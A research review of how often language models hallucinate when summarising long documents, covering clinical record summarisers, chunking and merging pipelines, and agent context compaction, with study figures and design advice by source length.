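Galileo, which sells a platform for evaluating AI models, compared 22 models at different input lengths in 2024. Most did best with medium-length inputs. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a news article about the test, describes inputs of under 5,000 tokens as short, 5,000 to 25,000 as medium and 40,000 to 100,000 as long. The models had to find particular information in a document, not summarise it. Galileo then checked each answer with its own detector, ChainPoll, which prompts GPT-4o several times to judge whether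 the document supports the answer.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94 with short inputs, 1.0 with medium and 0.92 with long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 with short inputs and 1.0 with medium and long. Each model had 20 tests per length, so the gap between 0.94 and 1.0 amounts to about one failure. A model that gives supported answers 94% of the time would have a 29% chance of giving them in all 20 tests.

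Most of the models showed the same pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the short texts came from six datasets, four of them public, while the medium and long ones came from private companies' documents, so the questions about the short texts may have been harder. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that hallucination always becomes more common as length increases, although all the models are now old.

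### A hospital tool that reads part of the record

Hospitals use language models to summarise patient records, which can contain years of notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built a hallucination detector that splits each summary into atomic facts. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared its output with doctors' judgments on another five. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671.

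This comes to about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary. Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but a detector can also flag a misread date or a correct fact whose evidence it failed to find. In the comparison with doctors, the detector disagreed with them on nine of 295 facts, or about 3%. If it is wrong equally often in the other summaries, the true rate is between about 9% and 15%. The comparison covered only five summaries, so this range is uncertain, especially if some types of patient record are harder to check.

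The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, so the length of a record is a poor guide to the model's input length. The unused notes don't necessarily hold 94% of the important information, because many notes in a record repeat one another or concern old problems.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a version of a similar Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that selected certain types of note and passed them to GPT-4. The input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, so the model would receive about the same amount of text for a patient with 20,000 tokens of notes as for one with 500,000.

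If such a tool made more errors for patients with long records, the cause could be notes left out of the model's input. Missing pages probably caused errors in the same way for the versions of BART and PEGASUS with low input limits. Patients with long records also tend to have more illnesses and medication changes, which would make their summaries harder to write even if the model read everything. Yesil Science gives no error rates by record length, so the 12% figure can't separate these explanations.

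When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both summaries in a pair can be correct if they select different facts, but with this much variation, a reliable comparison of long and short records would need many summaries.

### Rates from other clinical studies

Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) studied a task with a much shorter source, writing notes of medical consultations. Most of them worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and they tested their own system for generating documents. They proposed a way to classify its errors, compare successive versions of the system and assess the harm each error could do. They reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for medical summaries.

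The length of a patient record may not explain the difference between 1.47% and 11.79%, because the two studies also used different systems and ways of checking, and the hospital tool read only a small part of each record. The units of measurement don't explain it, since one wrong fact makes a whole sentence count as hallucinated, which should make the rate per sentence (1.47%) higher than the rate per fact (11.79%).

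Units matter more in the comparison with Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries. This sounds far worse than 12%, but it counts summaries. If each summary had 30 statements and errors were independent, a rate of 1.8% per statement would be enough to produce it. By the same reasoning, at 11.79% per fact, fewer than one in a thousand 60-fact summaries would be free of errors. (Real errors cluster, so the share would be higher.)

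Kornblith and colleagues counted misstated information separately from added information and found it in only 10% of GPT-4's summaries, much less often than additions. Both errors were most common in the section on the patient's care plan. A plan may be easy to fill in from prior knowledge, because many patients with the same complaint get similar treatment.

In a pilot at a Stanford hospital, draft summaries left out information far more often than they made it up. For ten weeks, a system emailed drafts summarizing hospital stays to 11 doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. The rates were 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content, according to epocrates' report on the study by Grolleau and colleagues. The system used newer reasoning models, but the doctors judged the drafts during their normal work and may have missed made-up content that looked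 plausible.

### What happens to the errors

Unlike leaderboards, clinical studies can show whether errors matter and whether anyone catches them. In the emergency summaries, the average error scored 0.57 on a 0-to-7 scale of potential harm, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Omissions were slightly more common than hallucinations, with 47% of GPT-4's summaries leaving out relevant clinical information.

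In the evaluation of Epic IP Insights, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its summaries with little checking. Checking takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, and only 45.3% expected it to make their work more efficient.

Doctors may also check less carefully than they intend to. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a trial of another Epic tool that covered 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the doctor-written ones, but senior doctors reviewing them found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries.

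## Trials of pipelines for summarising long documents

A summarisation pipeline divides the work into several steps, usually separate requests to the same model. Pipelines are common for long documents because each request can be short. Evidence on whether they reduce hallucination is mixed. With sources of roughly 7,000 tokens, splitting the source made summaries less faithful in one trial and slightly more faithful in another.

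### One pass, merging and updating

In the simplest design, the model reads the whole source and writes the summary in one pass. If the source is longer than the context window, part of it has to be cut.

*BookAsSumQA* (2025), a method for testing book summaries, describes two pipelines. Both first divide the source into chunks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. In chunk-and-merge, also called hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately and then combines the partial summaries, in several rounds if there are many. In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk and then revises that summary to cover each later chunk in turn.

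Both designs can introduce new errors. A model that merges partial summaries doesn't have access to the source. If one partial summary mentions that a director resigned and another that a director won an award, the model may treat two people as one. Incremental updating rewrites early material many times. A book of 133,000 tokens makes 17 chunks of 8,000 tokens, so a statement from the first chunk goes through 16 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of distorting the statement, the overall chance of distortion would be about 15%. At the same rate, two or three rounds of merging would give a chance of about 2% or 3%.

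### When splitting should help

Whether splitting is worth these risks depends on how fast errors grow with input length. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a one-pass summary of a source of L thousand tokens contains cL² errors. Splitting the source into k equal parts gives k × c(L/k)², or cL²/k. If merging adds m errors per part, the total is:

errors = cL²/k + mk

With c = 0.0004 and m = 0.1, the results are:

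| Source length (tokens) | Errors in one pass | Errors after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.22 (two parts) |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 0.40 (two parts) |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 1.3 (six parts) |
| 300,000 | 36 | 3.8 (19 parts) |

Splitting the source into parts makes the summary of the shortest source worse, neither helps nor hurts at about 32,000 tokens, and removes most of the errors at 300,000. The best number of parts is close to the square root of cL²/m, which is 6.3 for a source of 100,000 tokens.

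The result changes if errors grow only in proportion to length. Summarising a source of 100,000 tokens in one pass might again produce four errors, but summarising it in six parts would also produce four in total, and merging the summaries would raise that to 4.6.

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) develop this reasoning into a theory with three kinds of loss. "Task noise" is the loss from splitting up parts that depend on one another, "model noise" is the loss from the model's errors on the text it reads, and "aggregator noise" is the loss from combining the partial results badly. The final score is the ideal score multiplied by the share that survives each loss. If the shares were 90%, 80% and 95%, the system would keep about 68% of the ideal score.

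They prove that, beyond some length, splitting the input must give a lower loss than processing it in one pass, if the one-pass loss grows faster than the input's length and the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. Their experiments support the assumption of faster growth for some tasks, such as looking up a value in a long list, where most models' accuracy fell rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens.

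One of their examples shows why the instructions for each part matter. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, a model has to take the two smallest numbers from each part, not just the second-smallest, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same part. Splitting worked badly when models had to infer the name of a hidden character from a long script, because the clues were spread across the parts.

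Summaries of 128,000-token sources scored higher when the source was split into chunks than when the model processed it in one pass. The best chunk size was between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, depending on the model. But the scores came from ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE measures whether a summary covers the right content and may not detect an error such as a wrong date.

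### Two trials with opposite results

Wan and colleagues tested several designs with GPT-4o on five collections whose sources averaged about 800 to 7,600 words. They treated each document, or each section of a scientific paper, as one chunk. The model merged the partial summaries either two at a time or all at once. The researchers also tried incremental updating and a method that took more computation, in which GPT-4o summarised the documents in every possible order (120 orders for five documents) and then combined the results.

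In all five collections, these methods all produced less faithful summaries than a single pass. Incremental updating tended to keep its first summary or to move on to the last document, so in three collections the final summaries had no sentences to score for some of the documents in between.

Simple instructions worked somewhat better. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents could raise faithfulness for those documents, but telling it to focus on the middle ones did so in only two collections. The researchers did not tune their instructions carefully, so a different merging prompt might have given better results.

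*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* reports a more favourable result for chunk-and-merge. Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of Wikipedia texts of 7,000 tokens, either in one pass or by merging summaries of 2,048-token chunks. The researchers also tried three other remedies. MInference speeds up reading by letting each token attend to only part of the input. LongWriter is a version of Llama trained to write long texts. AdaCAD is a form of context-aware decoding, the method that reduces the weight of prior knowledge. The table gives detector scores from 0 to 100:

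| Method | First four-fifths of summary | Last fifth | Whole summary | Final drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 74.3 | 64 | 72.2 | 10.3 |
| Chunk-and-merge | 77.0 | 75 | 76.6 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 76.0 | 69 | 74.6 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 76.5 | 70 | 75.2 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 79.8 | 64 | 76.6 | 15.8 |

Chunk-and-merge nearly removed the drop at the end of the summary. AdaCAD widened the drop to 15.8 points, because it improved the rest of the summary but left the last fifth at 64. Averaged over the whole summary, the two methods did equally well.

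The average gain of 4.4 points is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists the average for Llama's one-pass summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia texts as 75.0 instead of 72.2, which would reduce the gain from chunk-and-merge to 1.6 points. The evidence that chunk-and-merge improves the ending is stronger, since the last fifth scored 64 in one table and 67 in the other, both well below 75.

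### Overlapping windows and a vote

The method proposed by Li and colleagues, SliSum, tries to remove errors by summarising everything several times. For scientific papers, it works as follows:

1. A window of 750 words moves through the paper in steps of 150 words. The model summarises each window, so it reads most passages five times.
2. A program groups sentences from these summaries that share many words and are therefore probably about the same event. It discards groups of fewer than three sentences.
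3. The model sorts the sentences in each group by meaning, and the most common version wins.
4. The model joins the winning sentences with connecting words, without changing what they mean.

In one example, a local summary gives "philosophy of science" as the reason for Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, a phrase from a nearby sentence about his influence. Another local summary correctly gives the law of the photoelectric effect. Voting should remove such a mistake if most windows produce the right version, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time, for example because the source is ambiguous.

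These are the scores from FactCC, a detector, on 100 papers from each collection:

| Model and method | arXiv papers | PubMed papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one pass | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5, incremental updating | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5, SliSum | 70.8 | 81.7 |
| Claude 2, one pass | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Claude 2, SliSum | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, one pass | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, SliSum | 66.4 | 72.5 |

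A further test on PubMed papers helps to separate the effects of the method's parts. GPT-3.5 scored 70.4 when it summarised the whole paper repeatedly and the vote chose among the summaries. With the vote, separate windows raised the score to 74.4 and overlapping windows raised it to 81.7. Without the vote, overlapping windows did worse than separate ones because their summaries contradicted one another.

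The vote also removes true statements. When a statement had to appear in three summaries, the final summaries of PubMed papers scored 81.6 for faithfulness and 51.4 for overlap with the reference summary. Requiring five summaries raised faithfulness to 83.9 but lowered overlap to 32.7. The vote can easily remove an important fact that appears in only one short passage, such as a warning about a drug's side effect.

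With LLaMA-2, SliSum took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as summarising in one pass. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on news articles of 500 to 3,000 words. FactCC scores for one-pass summaries fell as article length increased, while SliSum's scores for CNN and Daily Mail articles stayed stable from 1,000 to 3,000 words. However, FactCC is built on BERT and can't process a long article at once, so it could be responsible for part of the decline. Each test set had only 25 articles.

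### Returning source passages to the merge step

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested much longer sources. They used 151 sets of US court documents averaging 156,000 tokens and 194 recent books averaging 133,000. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which accept up to 128,000 tokens. For one-pass summaries, they cut off whatever did not fit, which is nearly a fifth of an average set of court documents. The other methods used chunks of 8,000 tokens.

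Ou and Lapata wanted to give the model source passages to check partial summaries against when it merged them. They chose the passages in three ways. In the first, a separate program extracted important sentences from each chunk. In the second, a search found passages that resembled the chunk's summary. In the third, the model cited numbered passages as it wrote, and the system kept those it cited most. When merging, the model received the passages either alongside the partial summaries or in place of them.

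The table shows results for the 70B model. AlignScore is a detector that compares the summary with the source. PRISMA compares facts in the summary with facts in an expert's summary, in both directions, so it penalises errors, omissions and true statements that the expert left out.

| What the model merges | AlignScore, court files | AlignScore, books | PRISMA, court files | PRISMA, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
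| Nothing (one pass) | 77.6 | 57.9 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Partial summaries | 76.3 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Partial summaries with extracted sentences | 79.0 | 58.5 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Extracted sentences only | 79.9 | 59.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Cited passages only | 85.8 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 21.8 |

Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. Their detector results support this mainly for the small model. With Llama 8B, merging lowered AlignScore from 79.3 to 72.9 on court files and from 60.7 to 55.8 on books. Adding extracted sentences raised the scores to 79.4 and 57.2. With the 70B model, plain merging lowered the score by at most 1.3 points.

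The best design differs between the two measures. Merging only passages gives the highest AlignScore, probably because the summary stays close to the wording of the source. But those summaries often focus on casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes, and they match the experts' summaries poorly. Giving the merge step 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages instead of 8,000 raised Llama 8B's PRISMA score on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached with both summaries and passages.

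To decide between the measures, the researchers checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand:

| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial summaries with extracted sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| One pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Partial summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Extracted sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

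The best and worst of these four methods are the same by PRISMA as by the hand check. But on books, PRISMA scores merging partial summaries well above one pass, while the hand check found almost no difference between the two. The hand check is also weak evidence, because its percentages for merging with and without extracted sentences match 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, and a difference of three claims in one book could easily be chance. The better evidence for returning passages is that PRISMA scores also rose for both models on both collections, by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

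### Why the results conflict

The main comparisons between splitting and one pass differ in several ways:

| Trial | Model | Typical source | Main measure | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 800 to 7,600 words | MiniCheck | Less faithful |
| *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* | Llama 3.1 8B | 7,000 tokens | Vectara's HHEM | Slightly more faithful, much better ending |
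| Li and colleagues (incremental updating) | GPT-3.5 | Scientific papers | FactCC | More faithful |
| Ou and Lapata | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Over 100,000 tokens | AlignScore and PRISMA | Lower on AlignScore, higher on PRISMA |

Source length can't explain the disagreement between the first two trials. The arXiv papers that Wan and colleagues used average 5,826 words, or roughly 7,500 tokens.

The model is a more likely reason. GPT-4o's one-pass summaries of arXiv papers scored above 91, so splitting could remove few errors, while merging could still add some. Llama 8B and GPT-3.5 had more room to improve. The two trials of incremental updating fit this explanation, since both included arXiv and PubMed papers but one used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 gained only 1.3 points on arXiv papers, which could be noise in a sample of 100.

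Summary length probably matters too. One-pass summaries in the trial by Wan and colleagues averaged about 200 words for most collections, whereas Llama's averaged 834. A long one-pass summary has more room for a weak ending, and the end is where chunk-and-merge helped most. That method works partly by having the model write several short summaries first.

The detector, MiniCheck, may also have scored merged summaries too low. It can give low scores to correct sentences that combine facts from two documents, and merging may lead a model to write more such sentences. A human check of 50 summaries from each method would show whether this happened.

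For sources beyond 100,000 tokens, missing text also affects the comparison. Part of the gain in PRISMA probably comes from processing the end of a court file, which was missing from the one-pass model's input. This is a practical advantage of splitting, but it isn't evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes on shorter inputs.

### Selecting passages first

A system can choose the important passages and write only from those, instead of summarising every chunk. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a model highlight important sentences and then write a summary from this plan. For long documents full of information, splitting the two steps into separate requests worked better than combining them in one. On US government reports, the best version raised scores on SummaC, which measures how consistent a summary is with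 its source, by about 35%.

A rise in an automatic consistency score such as SummaC may partly reflect closer copying of the source. In the trial by Ou and Lapata, merging only source passages gave some of the highest SummaC scores, but the summary written from extracted sentences alone had the most errors when checked by hand. Extraction also separates sentences from their context, which led BART and PEGASUS to connect statements wrongly in the human evaluation by Koh and colleagues.

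*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains models to select blocks of evidence before they summarise. In one case it describes, the model had to identify which statement about the novel *The Vegetarian* was strictly supported by an input of 31,340 tokens. The evidence could be traced to particular blocks, but the model's claims were still not faithful to it. The paper recommends checking each claim against the exact words that should support it, especially names, numbers, negations and who said what.

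### Reciting and citing evidence

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tests a simple remedy for the harm from long inputs. The model first recites the relevant passages, then answers the question in a new, shorter request that contains only the recitation and the question.

This raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of irrelevant essays. GPT-4o gained less on two sets of questions from RULER, a test of long inputs. Its largest gain was 4.0 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and it gained nothing on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

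Shortening the input doesn't explain the whole gain. Mistral improved by 5.6 points even with no padding, and GPT-4o improved by about two points on both sets at 4,000 tokens. Some of the benefit must come from restating the evidence or attempting the task a second time.

The method depends on accurate recitation, so the researchers tested only GPT-4o on RULER, not the weaker open models. It also needs a question, which an open-ended summary doesn't provide but each item in a template does. For example, a system could ask a model to recite everything about allergies in a patient's file, then write the allergies item from that recitation alone, or leave it blank if the recitation is empty. None of the trials covered here tested recitation on summaries.

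Citing passages while writing takes less computation. When Ou and Lapata had the 70B model cite passages during ordinary chunk-and-merge, AlignScore rose from 76.3 to 82.7 on court files and from 57.8 to 59.2 on books, but PRISMA fell on both. In the hand check of one novel, 60.0% of claims were correct with citations and 59.1% without. They also found that models had trouble citing accurately. Citations can still save readers time, because checking a claim against one passage is quicker than checking it against a whole book.

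### Training against wrong details

Developers can also train a model to get details right. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 pairs of answers about safety and environmental regulations, where a small error can matter a great deal. The two answers in each pair differed in only one detail, such as "70 MPa" and "75 MPa", or "shall" and "should". The training makes the correct answer more likely and the altered one less likely.

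The models had to list the requirements in a set of documents that applied to a particular case. The table shows the share of details that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong:

| Input length (tokens) | Number of documents | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 1–3 | 22% | 8% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 3–8 | 29% | 11% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 8–15 | 36% | 15% |

Over all lengths, the special training reduced the error rate from 28% to 11%. Ordinary preference training, with wrong answers that differed in many ways, reduced it to 15%. Retrieving relevant passages without training reduced it only to 23%. The specially trained model also made fewer errors on financial and medical documents, although its training data contained neither.

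Even after training, the error rate nearly doubled between the shortest and longest inputs. The longest inputs are poor evidence for this effect, because they exceed the 32,000-token context window that the paper gives for this model. The error rate did rise from 22% to 29% within the window, but the number of documents also rose, so the model had more similar rules to confuse.

Each time the source length doubled, the error rate before training rose by about a quarter to a third. If the number of details in a summary grew in proportion to source length, the total number of errors would grow faster than source length but much more slowly than its square. Splitting the source would then help less than the illustration suggests.

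### Summaries that agents write of their own work

Another kind of long summary has become common in AI agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. An agent's history of actions and results eventually becomes too long to keep. In compaction, a model summarises the history, and the agent continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now do this routinely, well before the context window is full.

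These summaries are a severe test of faithfulness because the agent acts on them and can no longer see the text they replaced. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that compaction introduces errors when the agent has the least room left to detect them. It proposes instead that agents mark the parts of their history they still need and the system delete the rest. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests twelve models by having each compact the history of a partly completed task, then measuring whether the same agent can finish the task from the compacted version.

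Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries by a widely used compaction tool. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them while doing tasks in simulated apps. A judge model checked whether each entry contained information from the app's outputs or the previous summary:

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
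| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Tasks still to do | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Min and Chen treat these rates as upper bounds because the judge tends to reject doubtful entries. The last two sections contain 15% of the entries but about 60% of the unsupported ones. The compaction instructions call for plans and next steps, which the history often doesn't contain, so the model supplies them. This resembles the problem with templates that require missing information, and it results more from the instructions than from input length.

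The unsupported entries often caused failures. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and 29 of those actions carried out a specific entry in a summary. The app's outputs contained no support for 22 of these entries and contradicted three more. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles they had asked for. The summary listed the task as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

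Errors did not build up over repeated compactions. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and tasks in one summary appeared again in the next. Each summary contained about four unsupported items, whether it was the first or a later one. A system therefore has to check every summary, not only the first.

Min and Chen's remedy deletes entries that the judge finds unsupported and leaves the others unchanged. A search first collects relevant passages from the history, so the judge doesn't have to read all of it. Across two sets of tasks and two agent models, the remedy raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

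The method is better suited to removing invented content than contradictions, because the judge decides whether an entry contains information from a source. An entry with the right name but the wrong date passes this test. Deleting entries also can't restore anything the summary left out.

Ordinary compaction lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the app tasks from 84.1% to 76.8%. The full histories reached only about 12,500 tokens on average, a length that current models can easily read.

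### Choosing a design by source length

For sources of up to about 10,000 tokens, one pass is the best starting point with a strong model. It gave the most faithful summaries in the trial with GPT-4o, and earlier experiments found little harm from input length in this range. Asking for a short summary also avoids most of the risk of a weak ending. If the summary must be 800 words or more, or only a small model is available, chunk-and-merge is worth trying. SliSum is an option when false statements matter much more than omissions, but the evidence for it comes from 2023 models.

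For longer sources that still fit in the context window, no trial here compares summarising in one pass with splitting the document, using a current model and a reliable measure of faithfulness. Xu and colleagues' results favour splitting at 128,000 tokens, but they used 2024 models and measured content rather than faithfulness. Newer models use long inputs much better, which should raise the length at which splitting starts to help. Xu and colleagues also found that testing each chunk size on ten documents was enough to choose one that scored as well, or nearly as well, as the best. An organisation that summarises many similar documents could compare one pass with splitting in the same way, if people checked the statements in each summary.

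Sources longer than the context window generally have to be processed in parts, since a single pass would ignore some of the text. The best-supported method is to summarise chunks and then merge the summaries, supplying source passages again at each merge step. Chunks of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens are a reasonable first setting. Incremental updating is riskier because it repeatedly rewrites early material and, with GPT-4o, lost material from the middle of much shorter sources. Few readers will check a summary against a source this long, so the system should attach a source passage to each important claim, and someone should at least check the names, numbers and dates.
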